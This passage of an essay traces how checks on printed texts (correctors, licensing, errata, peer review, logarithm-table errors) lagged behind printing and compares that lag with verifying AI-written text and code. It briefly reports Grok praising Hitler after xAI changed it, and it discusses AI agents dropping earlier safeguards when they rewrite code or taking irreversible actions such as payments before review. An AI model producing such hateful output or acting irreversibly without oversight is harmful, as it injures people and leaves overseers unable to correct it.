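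The term "peer review" was also new. Moxham and Fyfe date it to the early 1970s. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example, from 1967, concerns hospitals, and its first academic example is from 1971. Baldwin finds the term used in the mid-1960s for the way the US National Institutes of Health judged grant applications. *Nature* made refereeing standard only in 1973, more than five centuries after Gutenberg. As late as 1989, the editors of the British medical journal *The Lancet* complained that Americans were asking "far too much" of peer review.

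### Did peer review grow out of censorship?

In *From Book Censorship to Academic Peer Review* (2002), the historian of science Mario Biagioli traces peer review to the licensing of books. Kings generally required a licence for every book, but those of England and France let their scientific academies approve their own publications. In 1663 the Royal Society's Council ruled that before the Society had a book printed, two of the Council's members must read it and report that it contained only what was "suitable to the design and work of the society".

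The French rules were stricter. From 1699 a member of the Academy of Sciences in Paris could call himself an academician in a book only if the Academy had approved the work, either after a complete reading or on a report from members it had chosen. Academicians also served as censors, and in the 1750s about 40 percent of the royal censors in Paris belonged to one of the major royal academies.

In Biagioli's account, academies first read manuscripts to avoid trouble, as censors did. The state worried about sedition and heresy, while academies worried that a weak or fraudulent paper would embarrass them and lose them the king's support. Because academies also needed to publish to attract members and prestige, their reviewers gradually moved from blocking dangerous claims to looking for good ones.

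Moxham and Fyfe doubt that this describes the Royal Society. It licensed every issue of the *Transactions* from 1665 to 1708, along with about fifty books, but usually read them only casually. The presiding officer often approved a work on his own word, and the records contain only one refusal. A licence also did not mean that the Society agreed with the contents. When Robert Hooke would not remove some speculative passages from *Micrographia*, his 1665 book of observations through the microscope, the Council made him add a disclaimer that the Society was not responsible for them.

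Biagioli would accept much of this, since he also says that the early reviewers judged suitability and not quality. The remaining dispute is whether modern refereeing descends from licensing. In London, the long interval between the two makes that hard to establish. The Society set up its Committee of Papers 44 years after the last licensed issue, in response to Hill's mockery, and written reports came 80 years after that. Like the licensers, the committee cared about the Society's reputation, but so does any organisation that prints under its own name.

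The Paris Academy offers a better link between censorship and journal peer review. When the Duke of Sussex announced the Society's written reports in 1832, he said that it was following foreign academies, especially the one in Paris. But the French reports he admired were public assessments of discoveries, many of them made by outsiders, whereas the 1699 rule that Biagioli cites covered books by the Academy's own members. The Academy used both procedures, and one may have influenced the other, but this is a weaker connection than direct descent from censorship to journal review. The Academy decided against referees when it founded a new journal in 1835, because it wanted to publish quickly.

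Ada Palmer's remark that the Inquisition invented peer review concerns a different practice. At the end of her Dwarkesh Podcast interview, she credits Daniele Macuglia's research on the Inquisition in the years after Galileo's trial. In her account, the inquisitors felt a duty to verify the books they censored, and by the late seventeenth century they ran the most extensive experimental laboratory in Europe. Some wrote their own scientific treatises at night.

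She gives no evidence that later journals copied the inquisitors, so her remark is better read as a claim that the inquisitors did something similar first. Their checking was also more demanding than refereeing. A referee in London usually worked from the author's manuscript and could notice a gap in the argument or a claim that contradicted what he knew. An inquisitor who repeated the experiment could find out that a well-argued result was wrong.

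## How long the delay was and what caused it

Learned correctors were preparing books for Roman printers about 15 years after Gutenberg's Bible appeared, while *Nature* made refereeing standard 518 years after it, so "decades later" overstates the first delay and greatly understates the second. The delays in the table start from 1455, roughly when the Bible came out. First uses are only the earliest anyone has found, and the date when a practice became normal is partly a matter of judgement.

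| Practice | What it checked | First known use | When it became normal | Years after 1455 (first use / normal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctors and proofreading | Fidelity | Rome, about 1470 | In the better shops, by the 1490s | 15 / about 40 |
| Experts' published corrections of standard works | Accuracy | Regiomontanus on astronomy, about 1475 | No clear date (Vesalius 1543, Wright 1599) | 20 / unclear |
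| Licensing | Permission | Cologne, 1479 | In Church law, 1515 | 24 / 60 |
| Errata lists | Mostly fidelity | Italy, late 1400s | In England, after the late 1520s, though most books had none | under 45 / over 70 |
| Newspapers with a reputation to protect | Accuracy, indirectly | Strasbourg, 1605 | Eighteenth century | 150 / over 250 |
| Official drug handbook | Uniform recipes | London, 1618 (Bologna and Antwerp were earlier) | Still poorly enforced in 1815 | 163 / over 360 |
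| Specialists consulted on journal papers | Usefulness | Edinburgh, 1731 | 1970s, as refereeing | 276 / about 520 |
| Magazine comparing newspapers | Agreement between reports | London, 1731 | No clear date | 276 / unclear |
| Sea tables calculated twice | Arithmetic | Britain, 1766 | From the first almanac, but weaker after 1811 | 311 / 311 |
| Written referees' reports | Importance, sometimes accuracy | Royal Society, 1832 | 1970s | 377 / about 520 |

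The claim fits licensing and errata lists fairly well. It also fits proofreading if we count from when good shops did it routinely. But no check on whether printed statements were true became routine within a century.

### Other places to start the clock

By Ada Palmer's dating, printers waited about 40 years for steady profits. Counting from the 1490s, when those profits began, correctors appeared about 20 years before, the first newspaper about 115 years after, and written refereeing about 340 years after. The better printers had therefore adopted proofreading while printers were still going bankrupt, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a boom followed by a clean-up.

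Another way to measure the delay is to count from the first serious complaint. By that measure, London's drug handbook took 33 years, the Royal Society's Committee of Papers took one, and its written reports took two. Most of the long waits in the table were years when nobody with influence was asking for the check, or when the thing to be checked did not yet exist, as with scientific journals before 1665.

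These three complaints are well known partly because they worked. Niccolò Perotti's did not, and nobody set up the board he wanted.

### Missing knowledge

Checking a text's fidelity to its source required little that was new, because humanists already had practice at it. But checking its accuracy could require knowledge that nobody yet had. For example, Regiomontanus's moon tables left out the variation, an irregularity in the moon's motion that astronomers did not describe until more than a century after he printed them.

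The number of people who could make such checks also grew slowly, and print was part of the reason it grew. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Palmer gives the example of Lucretius, a Roman poet who explained nature by the motion of atoms. She says about two dozen people in the world could read his poem when Poggio found it, and there were no dictionaries or notes to help with the vocabulary. By 1600 printers had issued 30 editions, and she puts the readership at 30,000, including medical students who relied on footnotes and glossaries. If her rough numbers are even nearly right, part of the delay was the time it took for cheap books to produce readers who could criticise them.

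Printers kept reproducing errors that anyone could have found with arithmetic, so missing knowledge does not explain why the errors lasted. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and astronomers, surveyors and navigators looked them up in printed tables. Adriaan Vlacq published one of the main tables at Gouda in the Netherlands in 1628, with six wrong figures that later became notorious. According to *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article in the *Edinburgh Review*, all six recur in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, and in others from Paris, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. *Vlacq's tables in Chinese* (Roegel, 2012) lists the same six in a table made in China in about 1721, with the numerals in Chinese characters.

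Project Gutenberg credits the article to Babbage, but Dionysius Lardner wrote it, with Babbage supplying most of the technical material. Lardner thinks one mistake happened after proofreading, when two loose pieces of type, a 4 and an 8, stuck to the inking balls and the pressman put each back in the other's place.

Printers copied these errors for nearly two centuries because copying a table was far cheaper than recalculating it. The mathematician Georg Vega avoided all six in the ten-place tables he published in 1794, but London publishers went on reproducing them until 1822. The errors did almost no harm. The largest is one unit in the seventh decimal place, which would put a calculated distance of 1,000 miles off by about 15 inches, so users would hardly ever have noticed.

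Other errors were more serious. Lardner reports that one person found more than 1,000 errors in the first edition of the permanent tables that sailors needed alongside the *Nautical Almanac*. Another set of tables came with seven large pages of corrections, which also contained errors. Lardner chose his examples to promote Babbage's calculating machine, and *Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's methods, traces the modern emphasis on errors in tables largely to Lardner's article. His counts may well be right, but they don't show how many errors a typical table had.

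Respect for the established text also preserved some errors after scholars knew enough to correct them. Erasmus's Greek New Testament of 1516 became the basis of the version that later editors reprinted. The biblical scholar Bruce Metzger, quoted in Monfasani's *The First Call for Press Censorship* (1988), says this text withstood 400 years of scholars' efforts to replace it with an earlier and more accurate one.

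### Who paid for a mistake

Production costs suggest why a printer might skip a check he could easily afford. *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469* (Kostylo, 2008) puts paper and labour for a Venetian Bible of 1478 at about 450 to 500 ducats for 930 copies of 228 sheets each, or about two ducats to print one sheet for all the copies. A typesetter earned 50 or 60 ducats a year. If a corrector cost the same, he paid for himself by preventing one sheet from being reprinted every two weeks. But he saved this money only for a printer who would otherwise have reprinted the faulty sheets. A printer who left the errors in the book, or added them to an errata list, lost money only if buyers stayed away.

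Venetian printers complained of losses and blamed their rivals. The city left the trade almost uncontrolled in the 1470s, and Kostylo describes a market full of corrupt pirated editions and presses that closed after one or two books. In 1492 Paganino de Paganini told the government that a Bible had cost him more than 4,000 ducats, including equipment, and that unfair competition could ruin him. Printers wanted the sole right to print a title. Venice granted one such right in 1486, began granting them regularly in 1492, and had issued at least 254 by 1526.

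These monopolies could have helped accuracy, because a printer with no competitors for a title could recover the cost of correcting it. They were also open to abuse. In 1517 the Senate cancelled all existing monopolies and limited new ones to "new books and works" (Kostylo, 2008, *Commentary on the Venetian Senate's first Decree on Press Affairs*). This seems to have given less protection to printers who had paid to improve old texts.

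Buyers could have punished bad printing only if they could recognise it, and the earliest buyers of Latin classics often could. By March 1471, about a year after Bussi's edition of Pliny came out, Giorgio Merula, a scholar in Venice, had a sample of its errors ready to send to Rome. But the experts disagreed about how to correct the text. Perotti published his own Pliny in 1473, and his rival Domizio Calderini accused him of corrupting it in 275 places, with 400 printed copies as evidence. A buyer who wanted a sound Pliny had to choose between scholars who each said the other had ruined it.

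As books became cheaper, more of the buyers were people who could not judge a text at all. Primary Sources on Copyright summarises a 1516 letter in which the Swiss humanist Heinrich Glarean wrote that people were eagerly buying both genuine editions by Aldus Manutius and imitations, even when they were too ignorant to understand them. Buyers' inability to judge explains why false claims of correction were profitable and why newspapers were slow to earn trust. It does not explain why proofreading began so early, since buyers then had no better way of inspecting a book in advance. The correctors of the 1470s were more likely responding to critics in their own circle.

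### Were skilled readers scarce?

Correctors earned less than the best compositors, which is odd if people who could do the work were scarce. Outside printing, learning became more valuable after 1470. In Dittmar's 8,357 yearly salary records for professors at seven Italian universities, the median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker before printing spread and twice as much afterwards. Professors of scientific subjects gained most.

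Printing houses apparently did not have to match these offers. In 1664, correctors at the Plantin firm recorded a story, passed from one to another, that their predecessors used to get a rise after two years (Grafton). Printers seem to have had enough men who knew Latin well and had no better job, so a shortage of correctors can't explain the errors in ordinary Latin books. They could have hired more correctors, but they had little to gain by it.

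Specialists, however, were scarce. Plantin recommended his son-in-law Raphelengius for his study of Latin, Greek, Hebrew, Chaldean, Syriac and Arabic, and few people could have replaced him on a Bible in several languages. The same must have been true of anyone able to recalculate Regiomontanus's tables. This scarcity is consistent with the delay in checking technical books, but those are also the books for which missing knowledge mattered most, and we can't separate the two causes from the dates.

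### What rulers wanted checked

Perotti and the censors of Cologne asked for similar powers less than ten years apart. Perotti was worried about errors in Pliny. Pope Paul II had so little interest in scholars' quarrels that, according to Monfasani, he didn't read even the prefaces Bussi addressed to him. In 1478 Cologne's town council went to court to stop the sale of a book that challenged its authority. The next year the University of Cologne asked Paul II's successor, Sixtus IV, for power over the book trade and got it.

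Venice was different because it had an export trade to protect. In 1515 it appointed Andrea Navagero as official reviser of books, and Kostylo finds that the purpose was mainly to secure correct editions that would sell. This came 45 years after Perotti's letter and is the nearest thing to what he had asked for. By 1545 a Venetian decree had given the revision of books to commissioners of the University of Padua. *Commentary on the Venetian Decree of 1545 regulating author/printer relations* (Kostylo, 2008) treats their work as censorship.

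Rulers generally wanted checks on permission before checks on accuracy, which explains why licensing arrived in the 1470s and 1480s while official accuracy checks took centuries. They rarely paid much for either. Roman censors had no money, and the English Crown left the policing to the Stationers' Company. Britain did pay to have the *Nautical Almanac* calculated twice, but by then it had a navy and a merchant fleet that a wrong figure could wreck.

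No single cause explains the delay in every period. I think accuracy checks lagged before about 1600 mainly because readers often lacked the knowledge to make them.

 

After that, incentives explain more. Vlacq's errors survived because recalculating a table cost a publisher a great deal and brought him almost nothing.

### What these dates leave out

Several early attempts at checking failed, including Perotti's and Regiomontanus's, so a timeline of only the institutions that lasted makes people look slower to try than they were. In 1475 the theologian Petrus Negri threatened to take anyone who reprinted his book inaccurately to the bishop's court, and insisted on a competent corrector. During the Revolution, the French government had nearly 100 human computers calculate a huge set of tables, with at least two of them working out each number. Even then, the director sometimes got the same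 wrong answer from three or more of them. The paper currency collapsed, the printer could not fulfil his contract, and the tables were never published.

The dates of the first events are also disputed. History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship* dates Perotti's letter to 1471, but TEXT-inc, a database of fifteenth-century printed texts, cites Monfasani's argument for a date before August 1470. Some historians have taken a passage in Negri's book as the earliest licence to print. Monfasani reads it as an author asking the bishop who commissioned the work to correct and approve it, which authors had done before printing existed. If those historians are right, licensing began four years earlier than the table shows.

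The books that survive are a biased sample too. Readers wore out schoolbooks and threw away pamphlets, while libraries kept handsome volumes that few people used. Faulty copies can also outnumber corrected ones. The *Opus Palatinum*, a large set of trigonometric tables from 1596, had errors throughout its first 86 pages. Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recalculated those pages in 1607, but most copies had already been sold, and the corrected ones became very rare. A later editor, Schulze, worked from an uncorrected copy in Berlin and reprinted the errors.

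Calling the delay a "lag" also implies that people at the time felt a need for checking and were slow to meet it. Perotti and Regiomontanus clearly felt that need. But nobody in 1500 was waiting for refereed journals, and readers who expected a printer to interpret a text would not have counted all his changes as errors.

We also can't blame the violence of the period on slow checking. Religious wars and stronger states had causes besides print, and those causes affected the checks too, because the Reformation gave both Rome and the English Crown reasons to license books. Palmer attributes the destructive Italian wars of Machiavelli's lifetime to rulers controlling more wealth, which let them hire more mercenaries and buy bigger cannons.

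### Measuring the delay properly

A better measure would be the number of errors in each successive reprint of one text. Suppose the compositor sets each edition from the one before, adding *m* new errors, and the corrector removes a fraction *c* of the old ones. An edition with *E* errors is then followed by one with (1 − *c*)*E* + *m*. If the first edition has 100 errors, *c* is one half and *m* is 20, the next three have 70, 55 and about 48. The number settles at *m*/*c*, or 40, however many more editions the printer corrects.

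Errors increase if the compositor becomes careless. According to the preface to *Mathematical tables*, apparently by the mathematician Charles Hutton, the reason for the book was the fifth edition of Sherwin's once useful tables, in which errors had multiplied "beyond all tolerable bounds".

Babbage's logarithms of 1827 show the effect of reducing *m* to almost nothing. He had the proofs compared repeatedly with earlier tables, and his printer cast the pages as solid metal plates, so later printings did not need new typesetting. Lardner says the last reading before casting found 32 errors, and later readings found eight more, which the printer corrected in the plates. According to History of Information, nine errors remained in the first edition, the second edition of 1831 corrected them, and nobody found any others in later editions. Resetting the type for every edition had itself been a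 cause of delay, because it introduced new mistakes as fast as correctors removed old ones.

With counts like these for each decade, a historian could separate inherited errors from new ones and see how long a published correction took to reach most of the copies on sale. J. W. L. Glaisher, a Cambridge mathematician, published results on the errors in successive logarithm tables in 1873 (Glaisher, in *On Errors in Tables of Logarithms of Numbers*). Logarithm tables suit this kind of study because a computer can now supply the right answer for every entry. But the first one appeared in 1614, so they provide no evidence about the first 160 years of printing. For those years the best candidates are books that printers reissued often, like Pliny's, though scholars would first have to agree on the correct text.

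## How far the comparison between printing and AI holds

The more closely AI resembles printing, the more likely it is that checks on AI will lag for the same reasons checks on printed books did. Many people compare the two, but they draw different lessons.

### Who makes the comparison

Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor and the author of a book on the age of print, uses the comparison to argue for patience. In a 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, he said we are at "about the year 1480 in Gutenberg years", when books still looked handwritten and nobody could have foreseen the novel or the newspaper. He thinks change is slow enough to leave us time, though it is already late to begin studying it. He thinks Perotti, in his letter to the Pope, was looking for the editors and publishers who later picked out good work, rather than really calling for censorship. He believes we need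 new institutions of that kind now.

Jarvis's date depends on counting from the commercial web browser. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 puts us at only about 1454, when Gutenberg was still printing his Bible. The first correctors would then be about fifteen years away, whereas on Jarvis's dating they should already be at work.

In Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, notes that presses reached every major European city within fifty years because other people could copy the design. He sees open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify, spreading in the same way. Since governments can't direct thousands of models, he wants them to oversee AI's effects through audits and risk-based rules. His precedent is the Church's licensing rule of 1515, which Pope Leo X issued because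 he could not control the presses. Wheeler calls the rule ham-handed. It is also a poor precedent for overseeing effects, because licensers judged texts before the public read them.

Palmer's *We are an information revolution species* (2023) is more reassuring. She writes that people have lived with new information technologies for twenty generations and have always learned to recognize the fakes that each one made possible. She expects this revolution to be faster, but thinks we have an advantage over Gutenberg's contemporaries because we understand social safety nets. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she treats AI as a late application of the computer, as the newspaper was a late application of the press. Her evidence about fakes includes old advertisements, which look crude to us now, but sailors could not learn to recognize a faulty sun table in the same way.

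Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare AI models with print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use what others know. They stress that people inside and outside the trade had to work for a long time to establish editors, peer review and libel law. The dates of the checks on printing mostly support this, though proofreading needed little campaigning.

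### Taking the comparison apart

Printing changed many things at once, so a general comparison with it is vague. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) make such comparisons more exact by asking where in people's dealings with knowledge a technology acts, what principle it works on, and what mechanism puts the principle into practice. For example, an index and a chatbot both help people find information, but the index points to a source while the chatbot produces an answer, so lessons about indexes may not apply to chatbots. The paper also separates structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices.

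The table applies their method to checking.

| | Printing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Copying a finished text | Writing the text or code |
| Principle | Reproduce an original | Produce a probable response to a request |
| Mechanism | Workers set type once and press it onto many sheets | A trained model generates text piece by piece |
| Structural consequence | One mistake, or one correction, reaches the whole edition | Each output can be new and need not have a source |
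| Contingent consequence | Who checks, how soon, and who pays | The same |

The delays in checking belong in the last row. The wooden press didn't stop publishers from recalculating Vlacq's logarithms, so the history can't show that checking must lag behind cheap production. It does show some circumstances that made checking lag, and we can look for the same ones now.

Qadri and colleagues oversimplify their own example. They treat the end of scribal drift and error as a structural consequence of the press, but printed texts also drifted when printers reset the type, as happened with Sherwin's tables. They do admit that people can dispute the boundary between structural consequences and the results of choice. AI systems may be opaque by nature, or only because companies have chosen not to invest in explaining and auditing them.

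The comparison holds in several ways. Buyers of anonymous pamphlets couldn't tell where the text came from, and readers of AI text often can't either. Fluent AI prose can mislead readers, as the words "newly corrected" misled book buyers. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026) describes how such prose can make an explanation look established when it isn't.

When text becomes easier to produce, readers also lose a clue they used to have. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), the labour of preparing a manuscript was once a weak sign of effort. If researchers now submit *k* times as many papers to the same reviewers, the reviewers have about 1/*k* as much time to check each one. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, calls this general problem the "verification bottleneck".

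### Copying and composing

The largest difference is that AI makes new text cheap to write, while printing only made existing text cheap to copy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write new commentaries on it, whereas AI can.

In his 2022 Stratechery essay *The AI Unbundling*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson divides the life of an idea into five steps: having it, putting it into words or pictures, copying it, distributing it and taking it in. The press made copying cheap, the internet made distribution cheap, and AI is making it cheap to put an idea into words or pictures. Thompson doesn't include checking, which printing houses did just before copying. When an AI system writes something for one reader, there is no copying step, so the process lacks that point for checking.

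Suppose 300 people each need a guide to the same regulations. A specialist takes 40 hours to check a guide, and each user of an unchecked guide loses two hours on average to its mistakes. If all 300 buy the same printed guide, one check works out to eight minutes per reader and saves 600 hours in total. If an AI system instead writes each person a different guide, fitted to their own business, checking them all would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, to save the same 600 hours. Each check would take 40 hours to save one user two hours, so the users sensibly skip it and lose 600 hours between them.

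With these figures, a check is worthwhile only if more than 20 people share the guide, since 40 divided by 2 is 20. Even the small print runs of the 1450s were well above that. The threshold falls when mistakes are more serious. If an error could waste 100 hours of a user's time, checking his copy is worthwhile even if nobody else uses it.

An errata list doesn't help much either, because a mistake in a guide that AI writes for one user may not appear in anyone else's. Readers of AI output are in this respect like owners of manuscripts, whose copies could each have different mistakes. This gives us less reason to think that a corrector in every shop would solve the problem, and more reason to worry that much of the output will go unchecked.

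Many AI outputs also have no original. Printed books had page numbers and digital documents had links, according to *Traceable Scholarship*, but generated text can exist without relying on any source. Outputs without an original can be checked only for accuracy. That kind of check took longest to become routine in printing, so the history is a stronger warning for AI on this point than it first appears.

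Qadri and colleagues think that adding citations to AI answers cannot fully repair the loss, because the model has already blended its sources together. This seems too strong for checking, since a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true needs a source that supports it, whether or not the model drew on that source. But somebody has to read the source. *Traceable Scholarship* uses the term "hallucination laundering" for attaching sources to generated text without checking that they support the claims.

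The distinction between copying and composing is not sharp. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, generated nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. The output was a 99.2 percent match with the original, and most of the differences were in formatting or American spelling. People also ask AI systems to translate texts, and they can compare a translation with its original, just as engineers can compare a rewritten payroll program with the old one.

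### Shared software and the model itself

Some AI-written code goes into programs that many people use, where one check can again serve them all. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) draws on the software engineer Max Kanat-Alexander, who places programs on a scale from disposable to durable according to how much harm their failure would do, how many people and systems rely on them, and how hard they are to rewrite and maintain. AI coding tools mainly make rewriting easier, so a payment system that thousands of shops rely on needs as much care as before, whoever writes the code.

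When code takes little work to rewrite, old errors can return, a risk that printers knew well. *Disposable Implementations* considers a service run by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. The agents replace the old code instead of repairing it. A safeguard that someone added to the old code after a failure may disappear unless the materials for the new version record it. Schulze brought back old errors in much the same way when he reprinted an uncorrected copy of the *Opus Palatinum*.

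Shared code can spread a fault as an edition spread a misprint. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) compared AI-written programs with the existing versions. The only crashes in the AI-written programs came from old, unsafe libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that many programs use. Libraries for tasks such as command-line editing also caused failures in both versions, so comparing the two would not have exposed those faults. Repairing one of these libraries would help every program that adopts the repair.

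Singla and Davis (2026), in *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, suggest giving up some of this sharing because attackers can reach many victims through one library. They have AI agents write only the part of a library that a project needs. They think this suits functions that are narrow, stable and well tested. If 1,000 projects did it, a flaw in one project's code would not reach the other 999, but somebody would have to check 1,000 pieces of code instead of one library.

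Repairs also depend on users reporting faults. Estienne could correct his sheets only because passers-by stopped to read them. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI agents assemble free shared code for people who never read its documentation or contact its maintainers. If maintainers earn money only through direct contact with users, the model predicts fewer shared projects and lower quality. This is economic theory, not measurement, but the mechanism is plausible.

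An AI model is like a printed edition, because a company trains it once and then runs identical copies for everyone. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes how, in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed its chatbot, Grok, so that it would not avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to undo many of the changes. A printer could never correct every copy so quickly, but xAI could do so only because it ran the model on its own computers. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker has to hope they will replace it, as printers had to hope that readers would use an errata list.

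Testing the model is therefore the nearest equivalent to reading a proof, since one careful test can serve millions of users. Users learn less from a test, though, because it doesn't identify which of their answers are wrong. If a model gets one tax calculation in 100 wrong in tests, 300 users with one calculation each should expect about three wrong answers among them.

### Other differences

Jarvis thinks print became commonplace only around 1600, a century and a half after Gutenberg's invention. According to The Argument, ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users in 2026, or about one person in nine worldwide, less than four years after its release. This faster spread makes the lesson from printing stronger, because a fifteen-year delay in checking, short by the standards of printing, would now expose far more people to unchecked output. But a lack of knowledge should delay checking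 less this time, because many of the specialists needed to check AI's work already exist.

An AI agent can also delete a file or send a payment before anyone reads what it wrote. A wrong figure in a printed sun table did nothing until a sailor used it, and even then he might see the rocks in time. An errata list cannot undo a payment, so an agent's actions have to be checked beforehand, which makes the lesson from printing stronger for AI. Software does have one advantage over books, because engineers can run a program on test data to see whether it fails. A corrector could not test a treatise on astronomy that way.

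Harari says that AI is an agent, not a tool. Farrell and colleagues reject this and describe large models as summaries of what people have written, which users can search and rearrange. Their remark that such systems simply sample and generate text is out of date, because AI agents now write software that fails less often than the existing versions. But in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi still call it a category error to regard these models as early versions of self-motivated agents. The dispute matters less for checking than it seems, because a mistaken payment does the same harm whether or not the program that sent it has goals.

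Ownership also differs. Many small firms printed books, but training a leading AI model takes so much hardware that, according to The Argument, only the largest companies and nation-states can afford it. Wheeler cites an estimate of more than 8,000 open-source models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Thompson doubted in 2022 that AI must centralise. Both views are partly right, since older models now run on a single workstation, but training a leading one is still very expensive.

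AI has few producers, which weakens the lesson from printing in one way, because an inspector knows where to go. The English Crown used the Stationers' Company for the same reason, though not to check accuracy. Having few producers also strengthens the lesson, because the leading companies use overlapping training data and hire from the same few thousand researchers, so a user who asks a second chatbot may get the same mistake again.

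Finally, an AI system can read a draft or test a program, whereas a press could not read its own proofs. If AI cut the 40-hour check to ten minutes, each of the 300 users would gain by checking their own guide. This difference would weaken the lesson from printing more than any other. But this checking would work only if the checker did not share the writer's errors.

### The case for dropping the analogy

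Harari told a London audience in 2023 that AI is fundamentally different from any other invention, including nuclear weapons and the printing press (Fortune, 2023). If he is right that AI can make decisions and create ideas by itself, correctors and errata lists are poor models for checking it, because they dealt with printed texts, which do nothing on their own. Professional licences, contracts and courts, which societies use to supervise people, might be better precedents.

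Finn (2025), in *False Parallels*, criticizes how people use historical analogies for AI and considers many of the analogies reductive and misleading. She finds that they frequently make adopting AI seem normal, although some people use them to argue for caution. She also finds that industry leaders, including the president of Microsoft, have used them to play down disruption and make change look inevitable.

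Another reason to be wary of the comparison is that writers draw such different lessons from it. Jarvis, Wheeler and Palmer start from much the same history, but Jarvis argues for patience, Wheeler argues for regulation and Palmer offers reassurance. Jarvis also cites a 1998 paper by James Dewar of the research organisation RAND, who concluded that countries that tried to control the press fell behind. If one precedent can support all of these positions, people may be choosing the policy first and the lesson afterwards. European printing is also a single case, so it is hard to tell which of its features caused which results. And researchers can study how well people check AI's work today, which is better evidence than the record of sixteenth-century proofreading.

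These are good reasons not to predict the course of AI from the course of printing, but they are weaker objections to narrower comparisons. Finn wants historians to offer more clearly defined comparisons, including ones that bring out monopoly power. According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari also uses printing as a warning, citing the flood of printed claims about a satanic conspiracy of witches to show that more information does not cure error. His example concerns what readers believe, so it can still apply even if AI is an agent. The comparison of how much effort checking takes is similarly narrow, because it depends mainly on how many people rely on the thing being checked and how much a mistake would harm them.

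## What cheap code and text have done to human review

Programmers check one another's work mainly through pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone normally reads and approves before they become part of the program. According to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), this worked because reading code was quicker than writing it. Experienced engineers could review a change faster than a junior colleague could write it, so reviewers kept up without anybody planning for it. An AI agent can now write a thousand lines in the time a person takes to read a paragraph.

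The labour of preparing a manuscript was a similar safeguard in science. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that this labour used to keep out many unreliable papers, and that AI has reduced it much more than it has reduced the effort of checking.

### Why firms release unchecked work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turned this imbalance into an economic model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do.) For each task they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. In the simplest version, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so it falls as companies build more computers. The cost to verify is

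*w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until anyone can tell whether the work was right, and *S* is the expert's stock of experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether he backed the right company. Experience makes up for some of the delay, because an expert can often foresee how a piece of work will turn out.

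A firm gives a task to AI when AI costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than *B*, the most it will pay to be sure the result is right. These two conditions divide tasks into four groups.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work and nobody checks it properly |
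| Expensive to automate | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work and others have to trust them |

Suppose AI can cheaply do 40 percent of tasks, experts can afford to verify half of all tasks, and whether AI can do a task is unrelated to whether experts can afford to verify it. AI then does 20 percent of tasks with a proper check and 20 percent without one. If computing power doubles, AI does 40 percent with a check and 40 percent without. If experts also lose half their experience, verifying each task costs twice as much, and they can afford to verify only a quarter of tasks, assuming feedback delays are evenly distributed. AI then does 20 percent of tasks with a check, the same as at the start, but 60 percent without one.

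Catalini and colleagues expect experience to shrink because junior staff gain it by doing the routine work that AI takes over. They cite evidence of a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost training, but somebody would have to pay for it.

A firm may release unverified work even when it knows the risk, because it keeps the gain while other people bear much of the loss. Suppose an unchecked update would do $3,000 of damage on average, $500 of it to the firm, and an $800 check would prevent that damage. The check would save $2,200 overall, but the firm would lose $300 by paying for it. The publishers who reprinted Vlacq's wrong logarithms made a similar choice, though their errors did almost no harm.

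The model is purely theoretical, and part of its conclusion follows from its definitions. Once a check becomes automatic, such as running a standard test on a program, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution. What they still call verification therefore needs a person by definition, and we can't learn from the model how much of it there is. They also multiply the wage by the whole delay, which is debatable because nobody pays an expert full-time for years to watch one decision. They justify this by treating the delay as time during which the expert is liable for an undiscovered error.

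### More approvals and less time for each

Suppose a team approves 100 changes a month and four of them do harm. With AI tools it approves 300, and the error rate falls from 4 percent to 2 percent. Six changes now do harm each month, up from four. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the general rule that failures increase whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

The team also has three times as many useful changes, which may make the trade-off worthwhile for a shopping site. Naito applies the rule to fields such as patent examination and peer review, where errors can cause severe harm and the total number of serious failures matters more than the rate.

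The halved error rate also holds only if reviewers stay as careful as before with a third of the time for each change. A team with 60 hours a month for review can spend 36 minutes on each of 100 changes, but only 12 on each of 300. Research on patent examiners cited by Naito suggests that reviewers would become less careful. When promotions reduced the hours examiners were allowed for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

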